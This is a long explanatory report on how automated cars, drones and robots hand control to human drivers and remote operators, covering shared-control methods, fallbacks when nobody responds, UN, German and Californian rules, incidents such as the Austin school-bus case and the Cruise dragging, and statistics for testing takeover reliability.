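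The software started 3.4 switches per run and operators started about 11.7, compared with 9.1 when only operators could switch. Runs with more software interventions also tended to take longer, perhaps because the interventions did harm or because the software intervened more when people were struggling. Several participants called the software intrusive.

The software had to wait a couple of seconds after each switch before switching again, but this did not prevent the conflict. A longer wait would give operators time to finish a manoeuvre, but it would also delay help for an operator who had fallen ill. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the software should infer the operator's new goal, explain why it wants to switch and negotiate with the operator. It could propose a switch that the operator can refuse, and take control without consent only when a collision is close. The webcam controller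 accounts for operators who look away, but it can't recognise when an operator has changed the goal.

### Averaging two commands

Software can also combine the person's command with its own. The usual method is linear blending:

command = α × human + (1 − α) × robot.

The weight α runs from 0, when the robot has full control, to 1, when the person does. Raising it gradually makes the handover smooth. If the person steers 10 degrees left, the robot steers 14 degrees left and α is 0.5, the result is 12 degrees left, which is probably fine.

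*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) shows how the method can combine two safe commands into a collision. Suppose a pillar two metres wide stands ten metres ahead of a robot 60 centimetres wide. The person steers 20 degrees left and the robot steers 20 degrees right. Both routes are safe, but with α at 0.5 the robot drives straight into the pillar. It needs to turn about 7.5 degrees to miss it, so any α between roughly 0.31 and 0.69 causes a crash. A handover that raises α steadily from 0 to 1 spends more than a third of its time in that range.

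The software could block human commands that look unsafe, but the person sometimes has information the software lacks. In one of Trautman's examples, a crowd fills a corridor in front of the lifts. The operator hears that a lift is coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and sends the robot straight ahead. The software rejects the command because people are in the way, and the robot gets stuck at the edge of the crowd.

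Trautman's alternative assigns probabilities to combinations of what the operator, the robot and the surroundings may do next, and the robot follows the most probable combination. At the pillar, the robot would consider going left as well as right, and could choose left because the operator wants to go that way. Trautman proves that the method balances safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator as well as possible. The proof depends on having the right probabilities, which nobody knows in advance. The paper's examples are thought experiments.

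The method also applies when a startled driver looks up from a phone, wrongly believes the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. A car that switches control at the first touch would swerve, but one using Trautman's method would ignore the driver because none of its likely paths leads into oncoming traffic. This is safer only if the software has interpreted the scene correctly. In Tempe, the software predicted the woman's path wrongly until the last moments, and a sudden swerve by the operator might have saved her.

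### Handing over one part at a time

A car can also hand over control in stages. It might keep braking by itself and hand over the steering once the driver has checked the mirrors. That could have helped in the simulator study by Schnebelen and colleagues, in which many drivers changed lanes into a car they had not seen.

The lunar-arm experiment supports this approach. Using gaze and a button cut the average time per rock from 47.7 to 18.4 seconds and workload from 32.5 to 18.3 out of 100. Nearly three-quarters of the time saved came from picking up the rock. With a large target area, everyone placed every rock successfully. With a small one, people placed 135 of 144 rocks successfully using the joystick and 126 using gaze control, with average errors of 2.4 and 4.1 centimetres. The joystick let them make small corrections before releasing the rock.

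He and colleagues therefore suggest that the robot should do the fast, routine movement and the person should take over for precise placement. Adding the average time for a gaze-controlled pick-up to that for a joystick placement gives about 26.5 seconds per rock, well below 47.7 seconds. This estimate leaves out the time for the handover, which the experiment did not test.

The simulator also gave the gaze system the exact position of every rock, an advantage it would not have on the Moon. Timing started at different moments for the two methods, so the difference in total time is only approximate.

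Dividing control adds the risk that the driver will believe the car is still managing the speed when it isn't. The car should therefore show clearly who controls each part of the driving, and the handover of one part should finish before the next begins.

### Driving from a distance

Network delay affects a remote operator twice, because the operator sees the scene late and the operator's commands then reach the robot late. In replies to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, robotaxi companies reported average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. At Motional, pictures took 300 milliseconds to reach the operator, and commands took 80 milliseconds to reach the vehicle. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. Research cited by the senator's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but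 no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote advice.

If the total network delay is half a second and the operator takes one second to react, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 7 metres during the delay and needs about 33 metres to stop. At 10 mph (16 km/h), it covers about 2 metres during the delay and stops within 8.

Tesla sets such limits on remote driving. Its operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph, according to TechSpot. In its letter to the senator, quoted by Futurism, Tesla describes remote driving as the last step for moving a car that may be in a compromising position, after all other interventions have failed.

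Waymo's assistants only give advice. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent called emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

A forward-facing camera also cuts off a remote operator's side view and makes distances hard to judge, and the operator can't feel the vehicle move. In the Birmingham experiment, some operators had to drive closer to a sign to read it. The FleetScape pilots steered by the camera picture but used the three-dimensional model to work out where the drone was.

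When a remote assistant advises the car instead of driving it, the car can brake for a child without waiting for a signal to cross the network, and the assistant can study the cameras while the car is stationary. The main risk is that the assistant gives a wrong answer. Direct driving helps when the software can't find a way out or won't accept a sensible suggestion, but the person must then steer and brake with a delayed and partial view, so a low speed limit is essential.

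### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was travelling on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video.

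The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane beside it, and the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

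The investigators have not yet determined why the assistant gave the wrong answer. The assistant was in Michigan, so the case offers little evidence about the risks of overseas staff. The car had correctly stopped before it asked for help, and the mistake would not have happened if it had waited.

A car can treat an answer as evidence instead of permission. Suppose the software is 90 per cent sure that the bus is loading, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the bus is loading is

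(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

That is far too high to drive past children. A second "No" from another assistant would lower it to about 0.4 per cent if their errors were independent, but two people looking at the same unclear picture could easily make the same mistake. The request could instead include a replay of the bus stopping, ask whether the stop arms are out, and state that a "No" will send the car past the bus.

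The incident was one of several that Austin's school district reported. In December 2025, Waymo had told the US road-safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. In November 2026, the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). The query concerns whether the recall worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). A software update may improve how the cars recognise buses, but the Austin car also needed a rule for when not to rely on its assistant. It had no passenger to delay and could have waited until the bus drove away.

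## Deciding what the robot does when nobody answers

The Waymo car in Austin could easily have waited, because it had already stopped. Other robots are still driving, flying or holding something when a request goes unanswered, so their designers have to choose a fallback in advance and work out how long the robot can safely wait before starting it.

### Stopping from 130 km/h and from walking pace

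A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres while it waits ten seconds for its driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond and the car brakes at 4 m/s², about half as hard as it could, it needs another 163 metres and nine seconds to stop. Its software must therefore drive safely for 524 metres without help. A warehouse robot that travels at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² stops in less than 60 centimetres. It can request help and stand still until someone answers, so a three-minute wait delays its work by three minutes.

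The car can shorten the distance by slowing down while it waits. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to 80 km/h and then holds that speed for the rest of the ten seconds, it needs 332 metres in all instead of 524.

A car that stops in a motorway lane can still be hit from behind. The Ford in San Antonio hit a car standing in a live lane. A driver coming up behind at 130 km/h needs about 118 metres to stop, even with a one-second reaction and hard braking. A car on a motorway should therefore try to reach the hard shoulder, which means changing lanes without a driver's help.

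| Fallback | Suits | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the spot | Slow robots away from fast traffic | The robot blocks a fire exit, or something fast comes up behind |
| Slow down and continue | Vehicles that can still sense the road but need more time | The sensors have failed, or the traffic behind is much faster |
| Pull over | Cars within reach of a kerb or hard shoulder | The car has misjudged what is beside or beneath it |
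| Hold position | Drones and robot arms | The battery runs down, or the arm is pressing on someone |
| Go back | Robots that have just travelled a clear route | Something has moved in behind, or the robot has lost its position |
| Call another operator | Robots that can afford to wait | One network fault cuts off both operators |
| Avoid places where help may be needed | Robots with a choice of route | The trouble is impossible to foresee |

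A robot can often avoid situations where getting no answer is dangerous by asking sooner. A pavement robot moving at 1.5 m/s takes more than five seconds to cross an eight-metre road, and stopping halfway is dangerous. If it may need an answer during the crossing, it should get one before leaving the kerb. A planner for what Zilberstein calls a strong system applies the same idea to the whole route.

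### Drones, loads and patients

A drone that loses contact with its pilot can hover, but only for a limited time. Suppose it is two kilometres from base, flies at 10 m/s and has 12 minutes of battery left. The flight home takes 200 seconds. If the designer wants two minutes in reserve, the drone can wait 400 seconds for an answer before it has to leave, assuming that hovering uses about as much power as flying. A headwind of 5 m/s doubles the flight home and cuts the wait to 200 seconds, so the software has to keep recalculating the deadline. A drone that has also lost its position can't fly back and may have to land on the spot, which could be above a crowd.

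If a robot arm is holding a load when nobody answers, the fallback has to lock the joints and keep the grip, because cutting the power may open the gripper or let the arm sag. But if the arm has trapped someone's hand, it should release or back away. The software has to distinguish these two cases, even though a force sensor could give the same reading in both.

A robot operating on a patient may have no fallback that is safe for long. It can freeze, but the patient still breathes and may move against the instrument. Withdrawing automatically could tear tissue the instrument is holding. The second operator therefore has to be someone beside the patient who can free the instrument by hand, because a fault that cuts off a distant surgeon may also cut off a distant colleague.

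### The UN rule for standby drivers

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane automatically at up to 130 km/h while a driver stands by. It applies on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions. To be approved for more than 60 km/h, a car must be able to change lanes during its fallback. The Council of the EU listed the regulation among those that a UN forum might modify in June 2026, so these figures may have changed.

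The car must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control that only the driver can reach. This check suits the standby job because a driver who is reading will pass it and one who is asleep should not.

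In the table, a driver falls asleep just after passing both checks. The car is travelling at 130 km/h, uses every allowance in full, and then starts its fallback as early as the regulation normally permits.

| Time | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | Classes the driver as unavailable and gives a warning | 1.1 km |
| 45 s | Issues a takeover request | 1.6 km |
| 49 s | Makes the request stronger, with vibration | 1.8 km |
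| 55 s | Starts to stop, with hazard lights on | 2.0 km |
| 64 s | Comes to a standstill | 2.1 km |

The software must therefore be able to drive alone for more than two kilometres. A manufacturer can shorten this distance with a shorter checking period, but the fallback must not begin until ten seconds after the request unless the car or its driving system has a severe failure.

Waiting ten seconds before stopping prevents needless stops. In the earlier illustration of response times, 11 per cent of requests were still unanswered after five seconds and 2.3 per cent after ten. A car that began to stop after five seconds would therefore do so almost five times as often as one that waited ten. A driver can also take over while the car is slowing down, so most completed stops would involve someone who was never going to respond.

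If the need for the driver is predictable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h that means at least 524 metres before the exit, unless the car slows while it waits. If the need is unexpected, the car must request a takeover as soon as it detects the problem. It must still be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle, which the Ford and the Xiaomi relied on their drivers to do.

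The regulation also contains safeguards against a bad takeover. When a driver responds to a request by gripping the wheel, the car must check that the driver is attentive, for example looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors, before it hands over control. The car may also weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision, which could have helped many of the simulator drivers who steered into a car in their blind spot. The car must switch off entertainment on its own displays when it issues a request, but it can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand, and handheld devices delay drivers more than built-in displays do.

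The fallback allows for a driver who never responds. The weaker assumption is that a driver who holds the wheel and looks ahead is ready to drive. People can look at a hazard without realizing that they must act.

### Newer UN rules

Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance, in which the person supervises continuously. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that these systems do not completely take over driving and that responsibility remains with the driver. This assumes sustained attention, which people are poor at, so monitoring the driver matters more than under Regulation 157, where the software must handle the driving while it waits for the person to take over.

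UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems were adopted in June 2026. They consist of a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user", who takes over on request, from features that do not. If a feature needs a fallback user, the car must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state.

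The rules do not fix where the car should stop. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* expects it to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and gives as examples stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway or in the nearest parking space. These places carry very different risks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a UN meeting in March 2026 where Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. This approach suits cars that work in very different ways, but its effectiveness depends heavily on how well the authorities can challenge the manufacturer's argument.

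China's representative said at a January meeting that China's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. EU rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, drop driver-availability monitoring because these vehicles have no driver. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against transferring responsibility to the user while the system is driving, and against underestimating how demanding supervision is.

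### Rules for remote operators

Germany has regulated direct remote driving since 1 December 2025. The transport ministry's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) allows a remote driver to drive only one vehicle at a time, at no more than 80 km/h. The driver must be in Germany, be at least 21 and have held a licence for three years. Training has to cover network delay and the nausea that screens can cause.

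The ordinance treats the delay as part of the stopping distance. If the picture delay and the command delay add up to more than 0.2 seconds, the control station calculates a lower speed, and the driver must slow down to it:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 / total delay.

A delay of 0.25 seconds lowers the speed limit from 80 km/h to 64. The delays that Motional reported, 0.38 seconds in total, would lower it to 42. If the delay persists, the calculation repeats from the new speed, so a vehicle with a poor connection keeps slowing down. At 0.25 seconds, its limit falls from 64 to 51 and then to 41.

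The ordinance places strict demands on remote drivers but also requires the vehicle to cope if the driver disappears at any moment. Drivers must pass a breath test before each shift, and the control station continuously checks that they are present and attentive. If the driver leaves the seat, the vehicle must stop by itself in as safe a place as possible. If the driver is inattentive, the station gives a warning first. The vehicle must also detect a lost connection and stop without endangering others. Braking from 80 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 62 metres and almost six seconds, and during that time there may be no one who can see the road.

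California's rules focus more on the people around the vehicle. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

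The company can meet these rules only if someone is free to answer. In the invented power cut, cars waited more than three minutes for an assistant, so a fire crew in the same queue would have waited far longer than the rules allow. State law requires a dedicated telephone line for emergency crews, but the company also has to keep people free to answer it.

Britain applies Regulation 157 to lane-keeping systems. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes the system as in primary control on motorway-type roads, so the person is on standby.

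### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman pinned beneath it. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injured her.

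The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own location. Together, these errors led the car to move on instead of making an emergency stop.

The car was not waiting for an operator, but pulling over is also a common fallback for robotaxis that get no answer. The case shows that clearing the road is safe only if the car correctly detects what is around it, and failed sensors or software may be the reason it is pulling over. Suppose that staying put does 1 unit of harm by blocking a lane, while moving with a person under the car does 10,000. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 10,000, and a car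 that has just hit something can rarely rule that out with enough confidence.

A better rule after contact with a person is to stay still until someone at the scene has checked. A remote assistant may not be enough, because the cameras may not show the space under the car. The rule needs an exception for places where staying is likely to kill someone, such as a railway crossing.

Cruise also gave regulators an incomplete account. Fortune reports that the company at first told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California suspended Cruise's permit later that month. A law firm's review, released in January 2024 and summarised by Cruise, found that staff had played or tried to play a video of the dragging but had not pointed it out. The review found no evidence that they intended to deceive.

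The new UN rules may leave some bad fallbacks unreported. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International pointed out a gap in the draft in April 2026, two months before the rules were adopted. The draft did not require a report when a car completed its fallback but stopped in an unsafe place, or when it had conflicts with other road users on the way. Other provisions would presumably require a report if someone was injured, but they might not for a near miss during a pull-over.

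### Robots that get in the way

Robots that stop by default when nobody answers may stop too often and leave other people to deal with the result. San Francisco had this problem before the 2025 power cut. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) quotes a January 2023 letter in which the county's transport authority reported that unplanned stops lasted from minutes to hours and often happened at junctions or on bus and cycle routes. In August 2023, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews, and the company agreed to halve its fleet. Activists also found that they could disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet.

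Unnecessary braking can also cause crashes. Rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022, though that figure does not separate out those that followed a needless stop. Federal regulators investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking and closed the case after a software recall.

A blocked lane usually does less harm than a collision, such as the one in Tempe, where Uber had held back emergency braking to avoid needless stops. This is a good reason for a robot to stop when it is unsure, but not to leave it there. Suppose a stopped car closes a lane that carries ten vehicles a minute. After ten minutes, 100 vehicles have waited an average of five minutes each, a total of 500 minutes. If someone clears the lane after five minutes, the total is 125. Halving the length of a stop therefore removes three-quarters of the delay,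 compared with half from halving the number of stops.

An average doesn't apply when a driverless car blocks an ambulance, because a single minute can matter. California now gives emergency officials ways to move the car themselves, and the regulator can limit a company's fleet size, area or hours without revoking its permit.

Companies there must also report when a driverless car is stuck in a live lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. The report must include how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. Previously the regulator learned of such stops from social media and the news. But the definition leaves out a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes while it waits for advice and then drives off by itself. A company that wants to know how its fallback affects other people should count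 those minutes too.

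## Testing whether the arrangement is reliable enough

A company that counts how often its robots need help has one of the figures it needs to judge the whole arrangement. An uncovered failure happens when the robot reaches a limit and neither the operator nor the fallback copes:

uncovered failures per hour = limits per hour × P(operator fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the operator failed).

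For a car with no fallback, the last term is 1. If its software reaches a limit once every 1,000 hours and 3 per cent of takeovers fail, the car has one uncovered failure in about 33,000 hours. Someone who drives an hour a day would have one about every 91 years, but 100,000 such drivers would have about three a day in total.

Now suppose engineers make the software ten times better, so that it reaches a limit once in 10,000 hours. Drivers get less practice and become less attentive, and failed takeovers rise to 15 per cent. An uncovered failure now happens about once in 67,000 hours, so the car is only twice as safe as before. If failed takeovers had risen to 30 per cent, the car would be no safer.

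### Do people get worse as software gets better?

Lack of practice probably accounts for part of such a rise. Zhang and colleagues found that people resumed control a second faster on their second attempt than on their first. Suppose a driver who has had no takeover request for a year is a second slower than one who is in practice, and the spread of response times grows in proportion. In the earlier lognormal illustration, failures would then rise from 4 to about 10 per cent with a seven-second budget, but only from 2.3 to 3.4 per cent with ten seconds.

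Supervisors can fail much more often than 15 per cent of the time. In the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, 28 per cent of drivers crashed after supervising a highly reliable car for half an hour. But this figure comes from one deliberately difficult event, and the experiment did not compare better software with worse.

Drivers can also fail at a higher share of takeovers without any change in their skill or attention, because engineers tend to solve the easy problems first. For example, the robotaxi company Motional reports in a set of company letters published with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent in early 2026. Suppose that 90 of every 100 limits the software reaches are easy, and that drivers fail at 1.7 per cent of these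 and 15 per cent of the ten hard ones. The overall failure rate is about 3 per cent. If the software learns to handle all the easy cases, the rate will rise to 15 per cent.

A rise from 3 to 15 per cent is therefore plausible, but its size is a guess. Measuring the rise would require following the same drivers for years while their software improved.

A fallback reduces uncovered failures only when something triggers it. Suppose a car reaches one of its limits once every 1,000 hours. It issues a takeover request at 80 per cent of these limits, and 3 per cent of those takeovers fail. The other 20 per cent are silent failures, where the car issues no request, and the driver misses 30 per cent of them. Without a fallback, there is one uncovered failure in about 12,000 hours. With a fallback that handles nine out of ten failed takeovers, there is still one in about 16,000 hours, because silent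 failures don't trigger it. A test that covers only takeover requests would therefore miss most of the uncovered failures.

### Why participants look too good

Participants in an experiment usually expect a takeover request, and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, expecting one made people about half a second faster. With the seven-second budget, that alone would cut late responses from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. Few participants fall asleep or leave the seat during a short session, so the experiment would also miss the 2 per cent of requests that get no response on the road. The measured failure rate could be 0.7 per cent when the real rate is 4 per cent.

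A fairer test surprises each person with a single takeover request. Researchers could recruit people for a study of ride comfort, let most of the session pass without incident, then issue the request and explain the study's real purpose afterwards. An ethics committee would have to approve the deception. Further requests to the same person can show how quickly people learn, but researchers should report those results separately.

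The uneventful period before a takeover request needs to be long. In the simulator study by Schnebelen and colleagues, the request came after about six minutes, before most of the usual decline in attention. Even two hours can't reproduce the trust that builds up over months of commuting. A manufacturer of standby systems could test drivers who have built up that trust by occasionally requesting a takeover on an easy stretch of road while the software was still able to drive. One unnecessary request a year to each of 100,000 consenting owners would provide a very large sample. The method doesn't suit supervised systems, because nobody can safely stage a silent failure in traffic.

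Competing tasks should also be real, because a participant can drop a shape-matching puzzle without regret but may want to finish a message to an angry customer. Tests of remote operators should include newly qualified staff and people near the end of a night shift. Interiano reports that Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, assigns its remote assistants to 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's assistants work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Results from one company's operators may therefore not apply to the other's.

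Researchers should publish the whole distribution of response times and count people who never responded as failures. An experiment with 20 people has only an 18 per cent chance of including anyone from the slowest 1 per cent. Excluding participants can also hide rare failures. Schnebelen and colleagues left out five people, about 4 per cent of their sample, which makes little difference to a crash rate of 44 per cent but could completely hide a failure rate of 3 per cent.

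A test should also continue long enough after the takeover to include any crash that results. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) criticises Tesla for counting crashes in its safety figures only up to five seconds after its software disengages, whereas the federal crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. In one road study, drivers' attention to the road took at least 15 seconds to recover after a takeover, so a crash caused by a poor takeover can easily happen after the five-second window ends.

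### How many trials

If an arrangement failed 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. So after 300 trials without a failure, a company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out, and more are needed if any trial fails.

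| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 3% of the time | 100 | 160 | 210 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |

A good arrangement can easily fail such a test. If the true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is only 22 per cent. The company should therefore plan for more trials and decide beforehand how many failures it will accept. If it repeats the test until it gets a run with no failures, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

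The trials also have to be independent. Thirty people who each do ten takeovers provide 300 trials, but someone who is inattentive in one trial tends to be inattentive in the others. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 81 independent ones, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 4 per cent. People are also unlikely to be surprised by their tenth takeover.

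Showing reliability through test driving alone takes much longer. To claim fewer than one uncovered failure in 33,000 hours, a company needs about 100,000 hours of driving without one. The California DMV requires 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before a company can apply to deploy light vehicles. At an average of 25 mph, that is 2,000 hours. A company that completes those hours without an uncovered failure can claim only that such failures happen less than once in about 670 hours. The state also requires a safety case, so it doesn't rely on mileage alone.

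Measuring the two parts of the calculation separately takes less time. Suppose a car with no fallback reaches 20 limits in 20,000 hours of driving. The true rate is probably no more than 1.45 per 1,000 hours. If 300 people then take over without a failure, the true failure rate for takeovers is probably no more than about 1 per cent. Multiplying these two 95 per cent upper limits lets the company claim, with at least 90 per cent confidence, less than one uncovered failure in about 69,000 hours. Supporting the same claim by driving alone would take more than 200,000 hours, though at 95 per cent confidence. Measuring the parts separately works only if the trials resemble the limits that the cars actually reach, including the silent failures. A major software update can change both figures.

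### Testing remote operators

Remote assistants are easier to test than drivers because their work reaches them through a screen. A company can add recorded requests, whose correct answers it already knows, to the normal queue without telling the assistants which ones are tests. Airport security uses similar software to add images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. With 70 assistants on duty, a company could collect 300 answers in a day by sending each of them four or five tests. The tests also show assistants rare problems more often, which should help them recognise those problems.

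Waymo trains its assistants with recordings of real events and checks samples of their work. But people know they are being tested during training, and a sample of ordinary requests contains few of the rare cases that matter most. A hidden drill could show the assistants a school bus with its stop arms out, as in Austin, and record how many answer wrongly.

Even if every assistant passes, the system may fail when many requests come at once. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo could replay that day's requests at their original rate, with the usual number of people on duty, and measure how long cars and dispatchers would wait.

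### What seven companies would not say

Outsiders can't do the reliability calculation for robotaxis because they don't know how often the cars need help. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, but none disclosed this rate. His office, not a committee, issued the report that followed in March.

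Their reasons differed. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would let competitors follow its engineering progress. It also said the raw number of requests was "not material", because its software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. May Mobility argued that the rate changes quickly and that no standard measure exists, so comparisons could mislead. Tesla and Nuro cited trade secrets, and Nuro also cited security and privacy. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, and offered a private briefing on confidential matters. Motional described how its mix of requests had changed but gave no rate, and Zoox referred to its crash reports.

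Waymo is right that raw request counts would overstate how much its cars depend on people, but it could publish the number of requests that its software did not resolve and the share of those that people answered late or wrongly. May Mobility's objection is a reason to set a standard definition. Commercial secrecy is a fair reason to withhold figures by city and hour, but a weaker reason to withhold a single yearly rate from the public, or from a regulator who would keep it confidential. Baemin already publishes a comparable figure for its delivery robots.

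The companies also reported different network delays. Nuro gave 200 milliseconds one way, while Zoox gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds. None of these figures is a limit beyond which assistance must stop, although Markey's office concludes that each company seems to have set its own safety threshold. Waymo says its average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds", so the person probably accounts for much more of the wait than the network. That average doesn't show how long the slowest answers take.

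In 2025, the certification organisation TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. The audit examined training and procedures, and Waymo's account of it does not give a rate of wrong answers.

### What regulators have done since

Markey (2026) wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, asking it to investigate remote assistance, but accepted that remote operators may be an important safeguard. In June, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

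In July, NHTSA wrote to developers about driverless cars that obstruct emergency crews. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman (*US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*) that the agency also wants objective tests of how such cars behave, and aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. Testing the car alone would miss wrong advice from an assistant and delays in the queue, so the tests would need to cover the cars and the assistants together.

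Until 2026, companies testing automated cars in California had to report every disengagement, including each time a test driver took over for safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) argues that these reports gave little insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies now have to report a test driver's takeover only if it follows a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the software from driving reliably.

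The old figures were a poor guide because a cautious company whose drivers often took over as a precaution looked worse than a reckless one. But the new definition may leave out cases in which nothing malfunctioned and the driver noticed the system making a bad decision. Those are the silent failures that testers most need to count. Requests that a remote assistant resolves also go unreported.

Another California law, SB 1246, takes effect in July 2028. It requires on-site incident technicians, notice to local governments of system-wide failures, and wider reporting (Legal 500, *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, 2026). An earlier version, outlined by the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, would have set remote staffing standards and required remote assistants to be in the United States. The bill sent to the governor applies the location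 rule to remote drivers, according to the summary in his office's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines only give advice, so that rule would probably not affect them.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that operators often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish compares this to the way the person nearest an accident takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where a light on the control panel misled operators into thinking a valve had closed.

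After the Tempe crash, Arizona prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. This partly fits Elish's description, because Uber had chosen to rely on one person and had rarely checked on its operators.

One reply is that the operator could have prevented the crash but chose to watch television. Elish's argument doesn't excuse that choice, but it explains why punishing the operator is not enough. The next operator would face the same long, uneventful routes.

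Another reply is that people take more care when they are accountable. This is reasonable for deliberate acts such as picking up a phone, but less convincing for lapses of attention, because the performance of Mackworth's observers still declined when they were urged to try harder. Blame also doesn't always match responsibility. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, people blamed the human more than the automated driver when the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes.

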